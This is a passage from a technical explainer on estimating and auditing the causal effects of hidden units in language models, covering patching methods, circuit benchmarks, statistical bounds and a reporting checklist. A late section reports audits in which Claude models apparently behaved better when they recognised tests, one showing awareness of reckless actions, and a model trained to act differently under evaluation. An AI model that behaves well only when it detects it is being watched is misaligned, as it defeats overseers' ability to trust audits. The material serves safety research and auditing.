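Method P estimates every effect at half its true size, so it ranks the units perfectly but has the largest average error. Method Q is exact for every unit except B, whose effect it almost entirely misses, as a gradient estimate can when a unit is saturated. Its average error is still smaller than P's. Method R has by far the smallest average error but the lowest rank correlation, because it misorders four units that have very little effect.

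The problem gets worse with more units. If ten units out of 10,000 have an effect of 1 and the rest have none, a method that estimates zero for every unit has a mean absolute error of only 0.001. One remedy is to report the error on the most important components separately, as Zhang and Wang did for the five heads with the largest effects. For a shortlist, the most useful measure is recall at k, where k is the number of units the experimenter can patch.

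### Predicting the direction of an effect

Sometimes an experimenter mainly needs to know whether removing a component will raise or lower the score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares two ways of predicting this for learned features in four language models. The first is gradient-based and uses the attribution-patching estimate for the same prompt. The second uses a probe, which is a linear regression across prompts. If the right answer tends to be more probable when the feature is more active, the probe predicts that removing the feature will make the answer less probable.

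They then set each feature to zero on held-out prompts and counted how often the predicted direction was right:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement, so the probe's scores of well below 50 per cent don't mean that it usually predicts the opposite of what happens. The probe read only the last token of each prompt, where many features are never active, so it predicts no change when an experimenter removes those features from earlier tokens.

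A probe that reads every token could still be wrong, because a regression doesn't separate a cause from something that varies with it. Suppose two units always have the same activation on ordinary prompts, and the output copies the second. Regressing the output on the first unit gives a slope of 1, although changing that unit alone doesn't affect the output. Collecting more ordinary prompts wouldn't help, since the two units never differ on them. The gradient with respect to the first unit is correctly zero, because it is computed from the network's equations.

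Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effect of a small change to a feature almost exactly. The predictions still had the right sign in nearly all cases when the change was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the prediction error was more than half the predicted effect for most features. The study covered one layer in each model and relatively few features in Llama.

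### When the exact answer is misleading

An exhaustive measurement is exact only for the replacement value the experimenter chose. Yavuz (2026) shows in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how misleading this exactness can be. He selected 12 hidden units in Qwen3-0.6B based on how zeroing them affected the model on two-option questions, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Stockholm. Because 12 units have only 4,096 subsets, he could measure every one.

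Zeroing all 12 units lowered the logit difference by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. The selected units' individual effects summed almost exactly to the group's effect, which was similar on new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations barely varied between questions, typically by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. Zeroing the units therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular country or city.

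A method could predict all 4,096 zero-ablation effects correctly and still mislead a researcher about what the units do. The control with activations from other questions revealed this problem, unlike the control with random units.

### Programs compiled into weights

Researchers can know what a component does before testing it if they build the network themselves. Tracr, by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), compiles programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that gather information from several positions become attention heads.

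One example program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program. Here the tokens determine a variable that marks each "x", and this variable determines the fraction.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
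4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The compiled network has 14 residual-stream dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. One MLP block marks each "x", and one attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The architecture also requires an attention layer at the start and an MLP block at the end, but neither does anything. An estimation method that gives either of them a nonzero effect is wrong.

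Success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones, because the two differ in ways that can make the test too easy. In compiled networks, most weights and activations are zero, there are no normalization layers, and variables never share dimensions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction effect (INT) in 99 of 129 compiled programs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

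### Networks trained around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, combine a known circuit with weights that come from training. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They match each part of the program to a component of a new network, then train the network with three requirements:

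- **Behaviour:** the network must give the right output on ordinary inputs.
- **Matching:** if the program and the network both run with one matched part taking its value from another input, they must give the same output.
- **Strictness:** patching a component outside the circuit must not change the output.

Without the strictness requirement, components outside the circuit often affected the output. The network could pass the matching tests while doing part of the calculation in those components, so the supposed ground truth would be wrong.

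The trained weights are distributed much more like an ordinary network's than compiled weights are. However, the known circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so they don't provide correct answers for individual hidden units. The strictness requirement also allows a component outside the circuit to supply a constant that the network needs. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed components outside the circuit, some had an effect, but none did under mean ablation, so the known circuits are reliable answers only for some interventions.

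They scored methods on 16 of these networks by AUROC, the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention and removes those with little effect, did significantly better than attribution patching but was statistically indistinguishable from a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. The benchmark may partly explain attribution patching's weaker result. Training to perfect accuracy left the networks with very small gradients, which puts methods that use a single gradient at a disadvantage.

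*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) added eight networks to the collection to test methods that learn from other circuits, and divided the cases into 25 for training and 16 for testing. The paper's method represents each transformer as a graph of components and connections, labelled with activations and gradients. A graph neural network learns from the training cases which connections belong to a circuit, then scores the connections in networks it has not seen.

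The graph network's median AUROC on the test cases was 0.946. When Tan and colleagues stopped it from passing information between neighbouring connections, the median fell only to 0.926, so most of its success came from the features of individual connections. A different method, which fits a separate explainer to each network, scored 0.950. The training and test networks were constructed by the same process, so the graph network may partly have learned the patterns that process leaves in weights and gradients. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks constructed this way.

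### Scoring circuits by faithfulness

For an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of the correct components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), therefore tests whether the components that a method ranks highest can reproduce the model's behaviour. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

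Here N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full network's logit difference.

Faithfulness depends on how large a circuit the experimenter allows. MIB avoids choosing one size by building circuits from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections. If Cₖ is the circuit that contains a fraction k of them, the two scores are

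CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower circuit–model distance (CMD). The two metrics differ in how they score a circuit that outperforms the full model. A faithfulness of 1.5 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD.

In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, the full score is 1.3 and the score with every unit at zero is 0. Treating each unit as a third of the network, and joining the points with straight lines, gives:

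| Order of units | Method that gives this order | f with one unit | f with two units | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h3, h2 | Noising effects or Shapley values | 0.77 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| h1, h2, h3 | Denoising effects | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| h3, h1, h2 | Gradient times activation, placing h1 first in its tie with h2 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

These scores depend only on the order of the units. Noising gives h1 and h2 effects of 0.6 and 0, and their Shapley values are 0.8 and 0.2, but both methods get the same CPR. Multiplying every estimate by 100 wouldn't change the CPR either.

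A circuit can be faithful even when the estimate for one of its units is wrong. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of h1 as 0, but the measured effect is 0.6. The two-unit circuit based on this method still includes h1 and has a faithfulness of exactly 1. Faithfulness is therefore evidence about a set of components, and checking a claim about one unit's effect requires patching that unit.

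### Results on the benchmark

MIB uses four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and easy and hard school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs each task only with models that can do it. It also includes one network trained to implement a known IOI circuit, for which it reports AUROC.

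The table gives AUROC (higher is better) for that network and CMD (lower is better) for some of the others. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, colours | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
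| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Similarity between components, without intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients along the inputs did best overall across CPR and CMD. Surprisingly, exact patching scored worse than random on the known circuit, even though it had no approximation error. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also point out that exact patching measures each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Accurate estimates of individual effects therefore don't guarantee a good circuit.

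Scores also depend on the choice of ablation. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with mean activations. MIB tests all circuits with counterfactual activations, so it favours methods that also use them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients along the inputs, but it submitted results for only three combinations of model and task. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD was among the best on most of the combinations it tried, but on the colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared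 with 0.09 for attribution patching. The third team scored whole paths, which worked well on IOI in GPT-2 (a CMD of 0.02) but badly in Qwen (0.57). The organizers concluded that there was no clear winner, and they did not compare computing times.

Later methods have improved on the original baselines. GIM, Edin and colleagues' method for estimating joint effects, had the highest CPR of the methods they compared in ten of 11 combinations. On CMD, it scored about the same as integrated gradients. CPR uses the signs of the estimates while CMD uses only their sizes, so GIM's advantage may come mainly from better separating helpful components from harmful ones. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and the second best on the other two. These comparisons don't show whether GIM or RelP is better, or whether either beats every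 competition entry, since GIM's scores come from the public test set and the competition's from a private one.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness can also be unreliable for comparing whole circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They measured faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely a circuit's output distribution matched the full model's. On other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full model.

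In pairs of circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of the time, depending on the method. This also happened with circuits that the researchers made by swapping connections in and out of a known circuit, so poor search methods can't be the whole explanation.

Some disagreement between faithfulness and accuracy is unavoidable, because a circuit can match a distribution closely and still get a near tie wrong. But how often they disagreed depended heavily on the choice of ablation. In a task where GPT-2 is given a year and must complete a later one, faithfulness misranked 4.4 per cent of the edited pairs when excluded connections carried activations from other prompts, and 53.4 per cent when they carried zeros. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit rated more faithful was on average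 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to the altered conditions in which a circuit runs. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because the replacements disrupt it little. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 cases. They had selected cases of persistent misranking, so the result shows that the altered conditions can cause misranking, but not how often they do. Their accuracy test also replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so it doesn't directly show which circuit the intact model relies on.

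### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two circuits can also be equally faithful, so the score can't distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, only B or both units reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units but leaves a tie between the other two.

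Interventions on single units distinguish the circuits. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the full network's output at 1 because B is still active. The circuit with only A outputs 0 under this intervention, and the circuit with only B likewise fails when B is set to 0. Only the circuit with both units responds to every such intervention as the full network does, so in this example the smallest faithful circuits misdescribe the mechanism.

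Such ties occur in trained networks as well as hand-made examples. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists every possible explanation for small trained networks and finds several circuits with no error, and also finds that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence from Llama-2 7B that several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step.

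*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this in large networks. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of components that many circuits must produce nearly the same output. For example, thirty components have about 1.07 billion subsets. If each subset's score lies between 0 and 10 and we round it to the nearest 0.001, there are only 10,001 possible scores, so more than 100,000 subsets must have the same rounded score. Small differences in score don't change the model's answer as long as it leads the alternatives by a clear margin. The paper proves that some of these equally faithful circuits can have little overlap.

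Yavuz tested this for hidden units, using questions with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model has to link the tower to France and then France to Paris. He patched the activations of 12 units from a question about the first step into the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". Patching 12 random units never had this effect.

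A single unit was enough to change the answer in eight of the 28 cases, and the smallest sufficient set never had more than eight of the 12 selected units. In 17 cases, two sets with no units in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. He searched only among the 12 selected units, so there may be more alternatives that use units outside this group.

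Two different circuits found in a model could be separate mechanisms, parts of one redundant mechanism (like A and B in the example above), or two descriptions of the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) checks this by comparing how its circuits function as well as which components they contain, and finds that the circuits are not interchangeable.

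## Planning and reporting the analysis in a model audit

A model audit is a structured examination of a trained model by its developer or outside assessors, often before release. Before running any interventions, an auditor should write down the claim they hope to make about the model's hidden units, because claims that sound alike can take very different amounts of work to support. For example, an auditor can show that a unit affects an answer with one extra run of the model, but needs a run for every other unit to show that it is the only one that does.

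| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This unit matters on this input | One run with the unit patched | Another replacement value may give a different answer |
| This unit matters for prompts of this kind | Interventions on many prompt pairs, with a confidence interval | Prompts in real use may differ |
| These units suffice | Runs on new prompts with every other unit ablated | Another set may suffice too |
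| The model needs these units | Ablation of the whole set, and a search for backup units | The search may miss a backup |
| No other unit matters on its own | Measurement of every unit, or a random sample that limits how many the search missed | A sample always leaves room for some |
| These units match the model on every input in a region | A verifier's certificate | Verifiers can handle only small networks |

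In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, h1 and h3 suffice for the full score of 1.3. But it would be wrong to report that h2 doesn't matter, because it contributes 0.4 when h1 is removed. Ablating units one at a time shows only that removing h2 alone doesn't change the score.

### A budget for 600,000 units

Suppose a model has 600,000 hidden units, somewhat more than Llama 3.1 8B, and the auditor has 200 pairs of prompts. Patching every unit on every pair takes 600,000 × 200 = 120 million forward passes, or four weeks at 50 passes per second. The following plan takes a little over two hours:

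| Step | Passes |
|---|---|
| Estimate every unit's effect from gradients | 400 forward, 200 backward |
| Patch the 1,000 units with the largest estimates | 200,000 forward |
| Patch a random 1,000 of the other 599,000 units | 200,000 forward |
| Ablate all 599,000 together | 200 forward |

The audit uses gradients only to choose which units to measure. A wrong estimate therefore matters only if it keeps an important unit out of the top 1,000, and correction methods such as AtP* make that less likely. The random sample in the third step provides an upper bound on how often this happened.

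If a fraction q of the remaining units have an average effect above a threshold that the auditor chose in advance, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is about (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when q is 0.003. So if no unit in the sample exceeds the threshold, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.3 per cent of the remaining units, or 1,800 units. If one unit in the sample exceeds it, the bound rises to about 2,800.

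If no sampled unit exceeds the threshold, the upper bound on the share of units that do is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Sampling 10,000 units would lower the bound to 180 units, but would take two million passes. To be 95 per cent confident that the search missed no unit above the threshold, the auditor would have to sample 95 per cent of the remaining units, which takes nearly as long as measuring them all. A sampling plan that saves much computation therefore cannot support the claim that no other unit matters.

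The bound also limits only the number of missed units, so one of them could matter more than any in the top 1,000. Thousands of units below the threshold could also matter together. The last step in the plan tests for this by ablating all 599,000 remaining units at once. If the model still behaves normally, the top 1,000 suffice on these prompts, although the effects of helpful and harmful units among the rest may have cancelled out.

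### Bounding the largest missed effect

Counting missed units becomes less useful when the auditor treats each token position separately. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then has 2.7 billion hidden units to consider on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Even if a random sample of 1,000 contained no missed units, there could still be as many as eight million among the rest.

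Their own check for AtP* instead bounds the size of the largest missed effect, by patching many units at once:

1. Pick a random prompt pair, and put each unit into a set with a fixed probability p.
2. Patch every unit in the set and record the change in the output score.
3. Repeat this many times. For each unit, take the average change for sets that contained it and subtract the average change for sets that didn't.

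Every run gives some information about every unit. If the units' effects are additive, the difference in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of the unit's own effect. Interactions introduce a bias that grows with p. In the running example, ablating h2 has an effect of 0.4 if h1 is also in the set and no effect otherwise, so the estimate for h2 averages 0.4p. With p = 0.1, this is 0.04, while the individual effect of h2 is 0.

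The auditor then sets aside the units with the largest AtP* estimates and tests the rest. For each remaining unit, the null hypothesis is that its effect is at least some size θ. The bound is the smallest θ for which the auditor can reject this hypothesis for every remaining unit. The auditor does not need to correct for the number of units, because failure to reject the hypothesis for a single unit is enough to block the conclusion.

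Kramár and colleagues tried this after setting aside the top 1,024 units. In one case, AtP* had missed a unit with a sizeable effect, and the bound settled near that unit's true effect fairly early. In another, which looked at average effects over many prompt pairs, AtP* had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling as they added samples. That check took much less computation than patching 1,024 units on every pair. The statistical test assumes the averages are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues suggest resampling the data may be more reliable, though slower.

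### Held-out prompts and matched controls

Choosing units by their measured effects makes those effects look larger than they are. If 1,000 units had no effect and the measurement errors were normally distributed, the largest measurement would typically be 3.2 standard errors above zero. An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing units on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another. In the budget above, the auditor could compute gradients on one set of 200 pairs and run the interventions on a second set without increasing the number of passes. If the auditor then singled out the few units with the largest effects among the 1,000 measured, they would need a third set to measure those units again.

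A real effect also needs a baseline, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage. Huang made such a comparison for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. He divided 200 word-copying prompts into two halves and zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn. On the first half, he chose the five heads whose removal most reduced the log probability of the right answer. On the second half, the average reduction for these heads was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads.

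Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, so they might score highly just because damage to early layers spreads. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets that matched the chosen set's number of heads in each layer but excluded the chosen heads. These averaged 0.051, and none reached 0.412. Both comparisons reuse the effects of single heads, so they need no extra runs but don't show what happens when all five heads are removed together.

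The heads' effect on copying could still be part of a general disruption. A negative control tests for this by measuring something that the chosen components should not affect. Huang used simple sums. The reduction for copying exceeded the reduction for sums by 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets. However, nearly 8 per cent of the random sets showed a difference at least as large as 0.139. When he repeated the test with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27 per cent of random sets matched it. So these heads clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to it. Sums are also an imperfect control, because GPT-2 small can't do them. A task that the model does well would show unrelated damage more clearly.

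Hidden units also need to be matched by activity, because zeroing a unit that is usually very active changes more than zeroing one that is usually silent. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) matched units this way in language models that accept speech. The models listened to people describing a picture and judged whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each answer, the researchers selected 0.5 per cent of the hidden units, choosing those that were active more often on recordings that received that answer than on the others. They then zeroed these units on recordings of different people.

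One study compared each selected set of units with 20 random sets that had the same number of units in every layer. To pass, a set had to change both the average probability and the log-odds of the answer by more than the random sets did, after a correction for testing many sets. Seven of 24 sets passed, four of them with large effects. In one model, Kimi-Audio, removing the units selected for "healthy" changed the verdict on 88 per cent of the healthy speakers whom the intact model had judged correctly. Removing random sets changed it on 16 per cent, so in an audit without random controls, a change of 16 per cent could have come from units chosen by chance.

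Zhao and colleagues then compared the eight strongest sets with other sets matched for how often and how strongly their units were active. Six of the eight still passed, including the four with large effects. Those four also left the models' judgements of the speaker's gender unchanged, and three of them worked on a separate collection of recordings.

Even with these controls, the units' role is easy to overstate, because they mostly shift the answer in one direction. For the four strongest sets, 61 to 91 per cent of the change in log-odds was the same for every speaker, and the models still ranked speakers by impairment in nearly the same order. Information about impairment was spread well beyond these units, since a linear classifier trained on randomly chosen units distinguished the two groups of speakers about as well as one trained on the selected units.

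An auditor who follows the 600,000-unit plan already has most of a control group. The 1,000 randomly chosen units come from every layer, about 30 from each in a 32-layer model. The auditor can compare each important unit with these units from the same layer, and measure more where too few have similar activity.

### Confidence intervals that allow early stopping

Auditors rarely fix the number of runs in advance. They look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval less reliable than it appears, because its 5 per cent chance of missing the true value applies to a single sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred runs has many chances to stop when the interval happens to miss the true value.

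Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), which Asiaee published in July 2026, uses confidence sequences instead. With 95 per cent probability, a confidence sequence contains the true value at every sample size at once, so the auditor may stop sampling at any time. The auditor first specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. CIF then estimates the average score over both distributions.

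The simplest confidence sequence divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n the share

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval around the average then extends by

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

on each side. With 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.070, while the ordinary interval for a fixed sample size has a margin of 0.030. The difference is the price of being able to stop at any time.

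A second version gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. It uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, run by run, that the true average is not some candidate value m. If the average is m, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. CIF therefore rules out any m for which the gambler has reached 20 units.

Suppose every score is 0.97 and the gambler tests m = 0.90 with a bet of ½. Each run multiplies the money by 1 + ½ × (0.97 − 0.90) = 1.035, so the money passes 20 units on the 88th run. The actual method adjusts the bet as it goes.

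Asiaee applied both versions to IOI in GPT-2 small. He restored the clean activations of 3 to 13 attention heads in altered prompts and measured the fraction of the logit difference this recovered. Restoring all 13 heads recovered 0.972 on average. The betting version needed 102 runs to establish that the average was at least 0.90, and 357 to establish that it was at least 0.95. The simpler version needed 1,875 runs to establish the 0.90 bound. Restoring only the three Name Mover heads recovered 0.964, which is evidence that restoring them is nearly sufficient.

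In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a digit classifier's second hidden layer from 512 units to the 256 with the most variable activations. He then replaced some of these units' activations with values from another image, in both the reduced network and the original, and measured how often the two networks' predictions agreed. When he replaced each unit's activation with probability 0.1, they agreed 99.0 per cent of the time, and 64 runs were enough to establish agreement of at least 90 per cent. At a probability of 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9 per cent. A report of "99 per cent fidelity" would therefore mean little without the replacement probability.

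In 500 simulated evaluations of each kind, including some in which the results were checked after every ten samples, both versions contained the true value at least as often as they should. CIF also lets the auditor concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, and reweights the results so that the target stays the same. In Asiaee's comparison, this took more runs than plain random sampling, with a median of 118 instead of 88 to show that a poor reduction was poor, and 3,800 instead of 1,217 to show that a borderline one was adequate.

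In an audit of many units, the permitted error has to cover all of them. Dividing a 5 per cent error among 1,000 units raises the gambler's target from 20 to 20,000 units of money, and the example above then takes 288 runs instead of 88. Early stopping can offset some of this increase. Once a unit's interval lies entirely below the threshold, the auditor can stop measuring it and use the remaining passes for a larger random check.

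CIF requires scores with a fixed range, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100 per cent and any below 0 as 0. This can change the average. If a patch recovers 150 per cent of the logit difference on half of the prompts and 50 per cent on the rest, the true average is 100 per cent, but the clipped average is 75 per cent. The intervals also account only for sampling error, so they can be narrow even when a badly chosen replacement value makes the analysis measure the wrong effect.

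### Interventions in audits of Claude models

The clearest examples from recent audits concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass an audit and still misbehave in use. Auditors can try to suppress this recognition by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations or subtracts one. The vector represents a concept and usually changes many units, so the results show the effect of a pattern of activation, not of a single hidden unit.

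In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 per cent in the original evaluation to 8 per cent, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic repeated the approach on Claude Opus 4.6. Inhibiting that model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. This result comes from the model's system card, Anthropic's published document on its testing and safety, as quoted in another post, *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering*.

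Both results support the finding that the models behaved well in tests partly because they recognized them as tests. But subtracting a large vector may also damage a model in general, and a damaged model may fail to refuse harmful requests. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations, but such vectors aren't always harmless. gentic.news reports that a replication on GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, cast doubt on unrelated vectors as a neutral baseline. In the study of speech models, too, steering along the average difference between the two answers moved the verdicts no more reliably than steering along random directions of equal size. An increase from 0 to 8 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the results for random vectors.

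Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model whose hidden behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to add type hints, a kind of optional annotation, to its Python code more often when it appeared to be under evaluation. When they steered it with a vector made from the model before this training, it behaved during evaluation as it did in deployment. Steering can therefore reveal hidden behaviour of this kind, at least when researchers have trained a model to have it.

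Other audit findings come from reading a model's internal states without changing them. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it carries them out. Determining whether that awareness affects the actions requires an intervention.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar criticism of the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge model scored how strongly internal readouts connected evaluation awareness to a choice that the model made. On 43 per cent of transcripts, the score was high enough to count as such a connection. But cheema finds little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.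 Steering could supply one, as it did for the two earlier models.

Audits also use gradients for screening, the first step of the budget. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It then used gradient attributions to identify causally important features, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

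### Access to the model's internals

Anthropic's researchers ran the tests on the Claude models, and a developer can intervene anywhere in its own model. What an outside assessor can establish depends on what the developer permits:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Tests of behaviour |
| Reading activations | Finding units whose activity goes with a behaviour |
| Setting activations | Patching, ablation, steering and the random check |
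| Gradients | Screening every unit at once |
| Weights and code | All of these, and checking that each intervention goes in the right place |

An assessor who can set activations but has no gradients can patch large blocks of units, then search within the blocks that have large effects. Kramár and colleagues recommend this for single prompt pairs when patching one component at a time would take too long.

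Outside assessors have recently gained more access, though not always to model internals. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the organizations may receive model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. METR's terms include sampling from checkpoints (running the model to see what it produces). Goodfire will analyze the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and argues that the programme as a whole falls short of an earlier promise of employee-level access.

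Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then say how the removal affects its conclusions. This right would be very important for a causal finding, because readers could not judge whether an effect was large if the report gave its size but had to leave out the replacement value or the results of the controls.

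### A reporting checklist

A report of a causal finding about hidden units should let another team repeat the analysis. It should state:

1. The claim in one sentence, including whether it concerns one input, an average over sampled inputs, or every input in a region.
2. Where the prompts came from, how many there were, and which ones the auditor used to choose units and which to measure them.
3. The output score, the replacement value, the direction of patching, the token positions, and the exact point in the network where the replacement went in.
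4. How many units the search considered, how it ranked them, and how many the auditor then measured by intervention.
5. Each effect with its sign and a confidence interval, the rule for stopping, and any correction for testing many units.
6. The size of the random check, the threshold, the number of units above it, and the resulting bound on missed units or missed effects.
7. The results for random sets matched by layer and activity, and for at least one behaviour that the units should not affect.
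8. The effect of changing the chosen units together, compared with the sum of their individual effects.
9. What access the auditor had to activations, gradients and weights, who granted it, and what the developer asked them to leave out.
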